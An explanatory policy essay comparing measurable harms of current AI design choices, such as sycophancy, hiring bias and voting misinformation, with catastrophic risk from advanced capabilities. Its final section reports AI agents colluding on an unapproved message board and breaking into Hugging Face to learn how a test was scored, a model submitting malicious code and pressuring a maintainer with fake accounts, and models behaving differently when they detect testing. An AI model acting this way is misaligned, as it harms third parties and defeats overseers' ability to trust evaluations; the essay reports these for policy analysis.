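# Weighing the design of today's AI systems against the risks of advanced AI in public policy

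## What is being compared and how the question arose

Governments have limited staff, money and legislative time for artificial intelligence (AI), and two broad concerns compete for them. One is the design of AI systems already in use: their biases, their default settings and the behaviour their makers choose for them. The other is the risk that the most capable models will cause a catastrophe through misuse, failure or loss of human control. Researchers have argued since at least the mid-2010s about which deserves attention first, mostly under the labels "near-term" and "long-term" AI.

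### An agreeable chatbot and a capable intruder

Chatbots tend to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Their starkest comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases, even though the forum had ruled against the poster in all of them.

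The same team then tested how sycophancy affects people. In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were roughly 25% more convinced that they were right, and roughly 10% less willing to apologise or make repairs, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. These are stated intentions after a single conversation, so they are weak evidence of what participants later did. Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were keener to use it again, which gives developers little commercial reason to remove the flattery.

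OpenAI has traced one episode of this kind to particular decisions. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the chatbot had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. The company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because its standard evaluations looked good and the users in its trial liked the model.

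The second example is a model that can break into a company's network. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the attack, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours.

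The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do without them. A member of the public would not get the same help.

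### The terms

A design choice is a decision by a developer, or by a company that deploys the developer's model, about how an AI system behaves. It may concern training goals, the standing instructions the system receives before a user types anything, the requests the system refuses, or its tone. OpenAI's decision to reward thumbs-up clicks was a design choice about training. A default is what a system does or assumes unless the user asks for something else. Defaults matter mainly because of how many people they reach. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and acknowledged that "a single default can’t capture every preference".

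Algorithmic bias is a systematic, unjustified difference in how a system treats or describes groups of people. Developers seldom choose a bias the way they choose a tone. It comes from their choices of data, training target and tests.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Which models qualify therefore changes as models improve, but legislators need a fixed threshold. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, bases its threshold on computing power. It applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

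Advanced capability risk is the risk of very large harm from what frontier models can do, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The threshold for "very large" is a matter of convention. SB 53 sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, in the wording of the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, or at $1 billion in damage. Human extinction, the subject of much of the public argument, is about eight orders of magnitude above 50 deaths. People who agree that catastrophic risk deserves priority may therefore have very different events in mind.

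The same harm can fall under both definitions, because a design choice is a kind of cause, a catastrophe is a kind of outcome, and the first can lead to the second. The safeguards that the institute switched off are the clearest example. They are design choices about what a model refuses to do, and they make it harder for people to use a dangerous capability.

### From two factions to a public quarrel

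In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called people who think attention should go to existing and near-term AI "presentists", and those who think it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI later on "futurists". Baum traced the futurists back to the field's first decades, when I. J. Good warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. The early forecasts of human-level machines failed, and most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks. Some came to feel that they would lose respectability if they talked about anything more ambitious.

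The argument revived in the 2010s, as deep learning, the training of large layered neural networks, began to produce working applications. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) led more people to take the long-term risks of AI seriously. Critics soon objected. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that worry about superintelligence was a distraction from the discrimination that machine-learning systems were already spreading. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared this concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

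Baum's account of the motives has held up better than his labels. He thought much presentism came from professional habit, since engineers prefer existing systems that they can test. Some futurists simply wanted to build general intelligence, while others started from the ethical premise that future lives count as much as present ones and may be far more numerous. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality behind opposition to racial bias, once extended to future people, leads some futurists to pass over racial bias in favour of events that may be decades away. He proposed that everyone who wanted AI to benefit society should work together against those who pursued it only for its intellectual interest. He expected that in practice this would often mean emphasising near-term AI, because that was what policymakers would listen to.

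In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the perceived disconnect between the two a mistake. They argued that policies, research directions and collaborations that begin with today's problems could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so people who care about the far future have reason to care how that work turns out. People working on privacy or bias could in turn use the forecasting and contingency planning done by people focused on the long term.

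A public quarrel still broke out in 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with a long-term outlook, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title refers to their earlier paper on the dangers of large language models, which the letter had cited. They objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already occurring, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted rules that would force developers to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products produce.

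A second exchange began on 30 May, when the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 researchers, executives and others in signing a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. Both exchanges included a version of the distraction argument, the claim that attention to AI catastrophe reduces attention to harms already happening.

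Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, regard the picture of two camps as largely a caricature, but they do find real differences. Arguably the main one is a factual disagreement about how likely it is that someone will build an AI system that nobody can control. The two sides also differ in values, since one leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other towards protecting those who already bear the heaviest burdens. They often support the same policy proposals.

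### Four questions under two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, identified part of the problem three years before the open letters. Writers were using "near-term" and "long-term" to label clusters of issues that differed in several respects at once. One writer defined near-term issues by when they arise (society is "grappling with" them today) but long-term issues by technology (they arise when AI is much more advanced), so the two terms were not opposites. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions and stressed that each is a spectrum.

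Their capabilities dimension runs from the AI systems of the day to much more advanced ones. Sycophancy is at the current end, since Cheng and colleagues found it in ordinary models such as GPT-4o and the Llama-3 family. In 2020, a model that could break into a hardened network unaided would have been well towards the advanced end, but OpenAI launched one as a commercial product in November 2026.

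In their scheme, impacts range from immediate to distant. A flattering chatbot's effect on tonight's quarrel is immediate. Whether years of flattery make people worse at accepting correction is a question about the long-term impact of a current system, which a single-session experiment cannot answer. Most of the damage from a cyberattack would come within hours or weeks, so the supposedly long-term example may well have the nearer impact.

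The examples are uncertain in different ways. The cyber model's capability is well established, but the harm is unknown because it depends on who gets access, what the safeguards stop and how well the target defends itself. Sycophancy has been studied in preregistered experiments, while no comparable record exists for a catastrophic attack. There is good evidence that sycophancy does a small amount of harm per conversation, but much less about the total harm across conversations.

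Extremity refers to scale, since some people will work on impacts of any size while others look only at those that may be particularly large. "Large in scale" can mean either severe or widespread. A successful attack on a power grid or a hospital network would clearly be severe, whereas sycophancy is mild in each instance but reaches hundreds of millions of people. Prunkl and Whittlestone do not separate the two meanings, and much of the later argument about ranking depends on how to weigh severity against reach.

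The scheme also showed that researchers, by treating distant impacts and advanced capabilities as one thing, were neglecting the long-term impacts of fairly ordinary systems. Unjust algorithmic decisions, for instance, could make inequality very hard to undo. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own work in this neglected area.

Prunkl and Whittlestone treated the certainty and extremity of a problem more as motives for working on it than as facts about its timing. Problems with more extreme stakes tend to be more speculative and less well understood, so a researcher who cares about one quality usually gives up some of the other. These motives reflect disagreements about values, such as whether people alive today have a special claim or whether the worst off should come first. They also reflect disagreements about facts: how fast AI will progress, how severe each harm is, and whether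 anyone can usefully work on it yet. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" obscure which of these disagreements people are having. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's case did not depend on its coming soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already.

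By 2026 the labels fit even less well, because today's systems already have advanced capabilities. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the AI Security Institute acknowledges that AI agents took sustained action against real people during one of its own tests, one of several such incidents in the sector. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats the progress of frontier models as a change in the risks facing every organisation, which makes it relevant to this winter's IT budgets.

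Some design questions have moved the other way, from near-term to long-term concerns. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* warns that algorithmic bias, together with unemployment and corporate concentration, could lock in far more extreme inequality than exists today. Bristow and colleagues found that both camps appear to worry about path dependence, the way an early choice makes some later choices easier and others harder. A person can therefore care about a chatbot's defaults because of their long-term effects.

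### Three questions for a policymaker

Asking whether current design or advanced capability "matters more" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Asking which problem is larger means comparing total harm. The answer depends on values as well as evidence, because someone has to decide how much future people count and how to weigh many small harms against a few enormous ones. It also depends on which problems are being compared. Baum pointed out that a committed futurist deciding what deserves attention would compare transformative AI with nuclear war and global warming, not with near-term AI.

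The two sides can also be compared at the margin, by what the next official or the next million pounds would achieve on each. Suppose one problem causes 100 units of harm and a further million pounds would remove one unit, while another causes 10 units and the same money would remove three. The money is then better spent on the smaller problem. Ng's remark about Mars was a marginal argument, since he doubted that anyone could work "productively" on advanced AI at the time. That doubt was somewhat persuasive in 2015, but it is much less so where a government can build a test range in five months, measure what a model can do, and tell organisations what to fix. A marginal comparison can also include measures that help on both sides, such as a duty to test a model's behaviour before release, which people can support for quite different reasons.

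Lazar and colleagues based their case on urgency. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and they believed that most signatories of the extinction statement thought runaway AI was still some way off. If so, harms already under way should take precedence. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about timing, which differs from one capability to another. For cyberattacks, the timing has shifted quickly. In about eight months, models went from completing 3 runs in 10 against a weakly defended network to completing every finished run against a hardened one.

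The urgency of a harm depends on how much would be lost by waiting, not on whether the harm has already begun. OpenAI's full rollback of the sycophantic update took about a day, so that mistake was easy to correct once the company had noticed it. A hospital cannot rebuild its network in a day, and it would have to start before an attack. Today's design choices can also be the more urgent problem, if a default becomes so familiar to users or so profitable that no developer will change it later. A government might therefore decide that advanced capabilities are the larger problem and that its next million pounds would do more good in auditing hiring software, yet still begin with hospital networks because that work has the earliest deadline.

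## Measuring the harm from design choices in current systems

A government that wants to weigh current design against catastrophe needs some figure for what current design costs people. Four quantities go into that figure: the number of people a design reaches, how often it harms one of them, how severe the harm is, and how the same people would have fared under a different design. As a formula,

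H = N × (r − r′) × s

Here N is the number of people exposed, r is the rate of harm per person under the actual design, r′ is the rate under the alternative, and s is the average severity of a case. The result depends heavily on the choice of alternative. The same hiring model can cause harm compared with a better model but prevent harm compared with a human recruiter. Severity is the hardest quantity to measure because harms such as a lost interview and an unresolved quarrel have no common unit, so researchers sometimes ask experts to rate them.

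### What changes when everyone uses the same model

Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 5.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote in an October 2026 sample could have misled a voter. At that rate, a million voters who each asked one such question would get about 59,000 answers that could mislead them, while a county clerk who took 500 calls would give about 30.

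That comparison is unfair, though, because without the chatbots the million voters might have called 2,000 clerks, who together would also have misled 59,000 people. When N is large, one company's decision about a default can matter to the whole public, but that doesn't mean one model does more harm than many people who make mistakes at the same rate.

Errors are distributed differently when many people rely on the same model. Clerks who misremember a deadline do so independently, some too early and others too late. A model with an outdated deadline may give the same wrong date to everyone in the state who asks, and people who seek a second opinion elsewhere may get the same wrong answer. But a single correction also reaches everyone, as it did when OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic update in about a day.

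### One vendor, many rejections

The best evidence that shared software fails the same people repeatedly comes from hiring, where over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022.

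Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then either recommended or rejected each applicant. On average it rejected 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

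If rejections were independent and each had a probability of 0.418, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418 to the fourth power). In fact, 10% were. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. The 3% is approximate because rejection rates differed between positions, but the researchers' baseline allows for those differences, and the observed rate exceeded it at every number of applications.

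The likely reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so its models all scored the same record. In some cases two employers shared a model, and a second application got exactly the same score as the first. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, and found that repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict. The two sets of jobs differ in several ways, so the contrast is only suggestive evidence that using a single vendor caused the repeated rejections.

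When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of pymetrics' models, even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them. But applicants needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that this kind of exclusion is as bad as it sounds. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people go without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate whom the first firm ranks second may well get the next firm's job, because the top-ranked candidate is no longer available. They add that a single algorithm might make discrimination easier to find and remove.

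On their view, r − r′ is roughly zero when the harm is unemployment and the alternative is a variety of algorithms. The arithmetic is right for one round of hiring, but it leaves out how long each person stays out of work. Long unemployment does more damage than the same number of jobless months spread over several people. The pymetrics records cannot settle the matter because they show recommendations but not who eventually found work.

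The same records also show that combined results can hide bias in individual positions. Under US guidelines, a hiring process has an "adverse impact" on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics met this standard: its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of individual positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions, even though the company aimed to remove bias from every model it built.

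If the system had recommended every group at the rate of the most-selected group in the positions with an adverse impact, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations and Asian applicants 29,320 more. Few studies of a deployed system come this close to measuring N × (r − r′). These counts are probably too low, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers did not examine whether the games predict good work, which affects how much of the gap is unjustified. It is also unclear whether human recruiters would have done better. Kline, Rose and Walters found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of the positions they tested, but they measured it differently.

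### Hiring bias in language models

Employers can now use language models to read applications, a newer technology than game-based screening. Researchers test these models with the standard experiment used on human employers, in which two applications differ only in the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real job advertisements and asked whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

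GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, close to the 2.1-point gap among human employers in the Kline experiment. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most of the 13 favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no measurable gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair.

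A gap of that size means about 2,100 fewer callbacks for every 100,000 Black applicants, whether the screener is a person or GPT-3.5-turbo. If the test results carry over to real applications, an employer that replaced its human screeners with GPT-5.4-mini would discriminate less.

It is less certain that this carries over, partly because models can tell when someone is testing them. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage, again changing only the applicant's name. When the candidates in a ranking were identical apart from their names, the models described the exercise as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time and ranked everyone equal. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also ran disguised rankings, in which the candidates also differed in quality. The models volunteered that these were bias tests only about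 2% of the time.

None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests. For hiring, a larger follow-up ruled out any ranking penalty for Black names bigger than about a twentieth of a place. The data on lending and triage did not allow such a tight limit. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect measured. This is also a flaw in a decision tool, but an employer can fix it by shuffling the applications.

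Employers might ask a model about salaries as well as callbacks. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work history, education and skills, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a separate test on 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable, and the wording accounted for the rest.

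So a model can pass a test on callbacks and still propose lower pay for women. Results can also change with the background detail in a prompt. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context, and interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points. I would not treat the reassuring results for recent models as proof that they are unbiased, though the results make it hard to assume that a current model has the old bias.

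All of these experiments measure bias in a model's output, which leads to a biased decision only if an employer acts on it. A recruiter may ignore a suggested salary or follow it without thinking. The pymetrics study is the only one here with real applicants, and it also ends before the final decision.

### Flattery over a conversation and over several weeks

The measured effect of sycophancy depends heavily on how closely the experiment resembles ordinary use. As the previous section described, Cheng and colleagues found that participants who discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic chatbot became about 10% less willing to repair it. In another experiment, which used hypothetical conflicts, they found a drop of 28%. The experiments also differed in other ways, but estimates of the effect across hundreds of millions of users should start from the smaller number.

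The team also suggests, plausibly, that the effect arose because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. Users' personal traits made some difference, but sycophancy remained the main influence, so the problem probably isn't confined to a vulnerable minority.

Researchers have begun to follow people for longer than one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tracked participants who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot over several weeks. The conversations consistently made participants feel good at the time, but did not make them more intellectually humble or more connected to the people in their lives, as support from other people typically does. As the title indicates, participants also came to find dealing with other people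 harder.

Most participants who had a choice picked the sycophantic chatbot over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not for the quality of its advice. This complicates the choice of r′, because if one developer makes its default less flattering, some users will ask for the flattery back or move to a competitor, and the benefit will be smaller than a laboratory comparison suggests.

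On this point, most people are probably better off talking to another person, since people endorse a user's actions less readily than chatbots do. That comparison doesn't apply to someone with nobody to confide in. No experiment has measured how many friendships or marriages turned out differently because of a chatbot, so any estimate of the harm's severity is still close to a guess.

### Ten minutes of help

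Chatbots also usually answer at once and in full, whereas a good tutor would often hold back. This default is a design choice, though it is so familiar that it hardly looks like one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reports three randomised experiments on how about ten minutes of such help affects people's work afterwards, when they no longer have it.

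In the first experiment, 354 Americans recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay. Liu and colleagues therefore treated skipping as a measure of persistence.

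The AI group did better than the control group while it had the assistant and worse afterwards. The table gives the results for the last three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
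| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The researchers point out a serious flaw in their first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant in the AI group could reach three by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The remaining control group was therefore probably better at fractions than the AI group to begin with.

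The second experiment fixed this by testing all 667 participants before the assistant appeared. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions the group had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the assistant. The exclusion rates were now almost equal. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The gap in skipping was not statistically significant (P = 0.239).

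In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. The AI group could use the assistant for the first five questions but not for the last three. Both gaps were significant, although the researchers counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip, reasoning that nobody could read the text that fast.

The loss of performance appears in all three experiments. The evidence for a loss of persistence is weaker, because it was significant in two of them but not in the largest. If I had to pick one number for the effect on arithmetic performance, I would pick the 6 points from the second experiment, not the 16 from the first.

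How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the few who ignored it did best, solving 89%. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the kind of person who asks for hints, even though the groups had scored similarly on the first test.

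The experiments randomly assigned people to an assistant or no assistant, but anyone who wants to regulate an assistant's default behavior needs a comparison between one that answers immediately and one that offers a hint first. Liu and colleagues expect little from add-ons such as a tutoring mode, because users would still be tempted to ask for the answer. They want developers to train models for users' long-term competence.

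No one tested the participants again the next day. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which would make unaided work feel harder and encourage more reliance on AI. This effect could build up over years of use. The dip could also be a brief reaction to losing a convenient tool, and in many jobs nobody will take the tool away. The case for concern is strongest in schools, because a pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra.

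### Default answers on voting and politics

Questions about how to vote have correct answers, so errors are fairly easy to count. In the October test, Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that Gardner founded, asked seven AI services common voter questions, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. The services included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were inaccurate or outdated. The 5.9% that could mislead a voter are those that might lead someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

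By Gardner's figures, about a third of Claude's answers on voting were inaccurate or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. These figures provide a realistic r′, because a product already on the market made far fewer errors than some of its competitors. They call for some caution because they come from an interim report, and the nonprofit was withholding its full methodology until the final one.

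The measured rate also depends on what counts as an error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of responses to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could meaningfully mislead. More than half of the problem answers were merely incomplete or unclear. CyberScoop reported that two models' error rates had fallen to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Yet ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor 88.9% of the time, and such an omission could matter to a voter as much as a mistake.

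These figures don't measure how many votes were lost. To count those, researchers would need to know how many people relied on a wrong answer and how many of them would otherwise have found the right one from an election office or an ordinary search.

The defaults serve speakers of some languages worse than others. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal does less damage than a wrong date, but it leaves Spanish speakers with less help from the same product.

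Political leanings are harder to measure, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the evaluator Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. On elections, 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines three faults, and nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so the 90% doesn't measure how far the chatbots lean or in which direction.

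A user's question can also bias the answer. When the nonprofit's researchers asked about attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of the chatbots' citations to 4%, while the shares of local news and partisan outlets rose. Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion by AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI tends to mirror users' biases. He had nonetheless found it useful before a school board election. He gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with its picks.

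A test that asks every model the same neutral questions will not detect a chatbot mirroring its users' political views, which could leave two voters with opposite views both more confident. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to compare a chatbot's effect on people's opinions or votes with that of the newspapers and friends they would otherwise have consulted, which also have leanings.

### The states' allegations against OpenAI

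The most severe harms that people attribute to current chatbots also have the weakest estimates of frequency. On 14 October 2026, eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

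According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states also argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that it then abused their trust by reinforcing delusions and helping to plan violence. The evidence on sycophancy makes the first claim plausible as a description of how ChatGPT behaves, but it does not establish OpenAI's intent or that flattery caused any particular death or injury.

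OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, but acknowledged that no system can be perfect. It said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. According to company figures that Levy also reports, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and on average they spend under 15 minutes a day on it.

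Neither side's public case contains a rate of harm. The lawsuits describe what allegedly happened to some users but don't show how common it is among all users. OpenAI gives averages, but an average of 15 minutes is compatible with a small number of teenagers talking to the chatbot for hours, and those are the teenagers the states are worried about. A proper estimate would compare outcomes for vulnerable people who use ChatGPT with outcomes for similar people who don't, and it would have to include anyone the chatbot persuaded to seek help. OpenAI's conversation records would be the obvious place to start.

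## Estimating the risk from advanced capabilities

The harms in the last section are hard to count, but they have happened. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can use past cases to estimate how often one would occur.

The absence of an AI disaster so far is weak evidence of safety, because the record is short. If a disaster has the same probability p every year, the probability of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about four years ago. Setting (1 − p)^4 equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.53, so at the usual 95% level of confidence, four years without a disaster rule out only an annual risk above 53%. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for safety, because it assumes that the models of 2026 are no more dangerous than those of 2022.

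It helps to break the disaster into steps:

P = c × a × f × d

Here c is the probability that models become able to cause enough damage within the period. Given that ability, a is the probability that a person uses a model to attempt such damage, or that a model attempts it on its own. If there is an attempt, f is the probability that safeguards and defences fail to stop it, and d is the probability that the damage then reaches whatever threshold counts as a catastrophe. Tests of what models can do mostly help estimate c, and incidents mostly help estimate a and f. We have little evidence for estimating d and must rely mainly on judgement.

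Because the probabilities of the four steps are multiplied, modest disagreements about each step produce a large disagreement about the result. Someone who gives every step a probability of 0.5 gets 6.25%, and someone who gives every step 0.2 gets 0.16%. They differ by a factor of 2.5 on each step and 39 overall. Published estimates differ by even more.

### Two break-ins and a wave of attacks

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and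 that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident that July, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model did not attack any less often,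 although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. Researchers who audited models for hiring bias met the same difficulty.

Before that summer, it was reasonable to doubt that a model would leave its assigned exercise and attack a real third party. Both incidents are evidence that a is not negligible. They are weaker evidence about f, because both happened during tests of attacking skill, and the institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The Hugging Face case does show that one safeguard, the isolation of the agents, failed at a leading developer. Neither incident is much evidence about d, because agents that are after a scoring scheme have no reason to do more damage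 than getting it requires.

Attacks by criminals and states provide a different kind of evidence. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was about eight times that in the spring, and many of the breaches probably involved AI.

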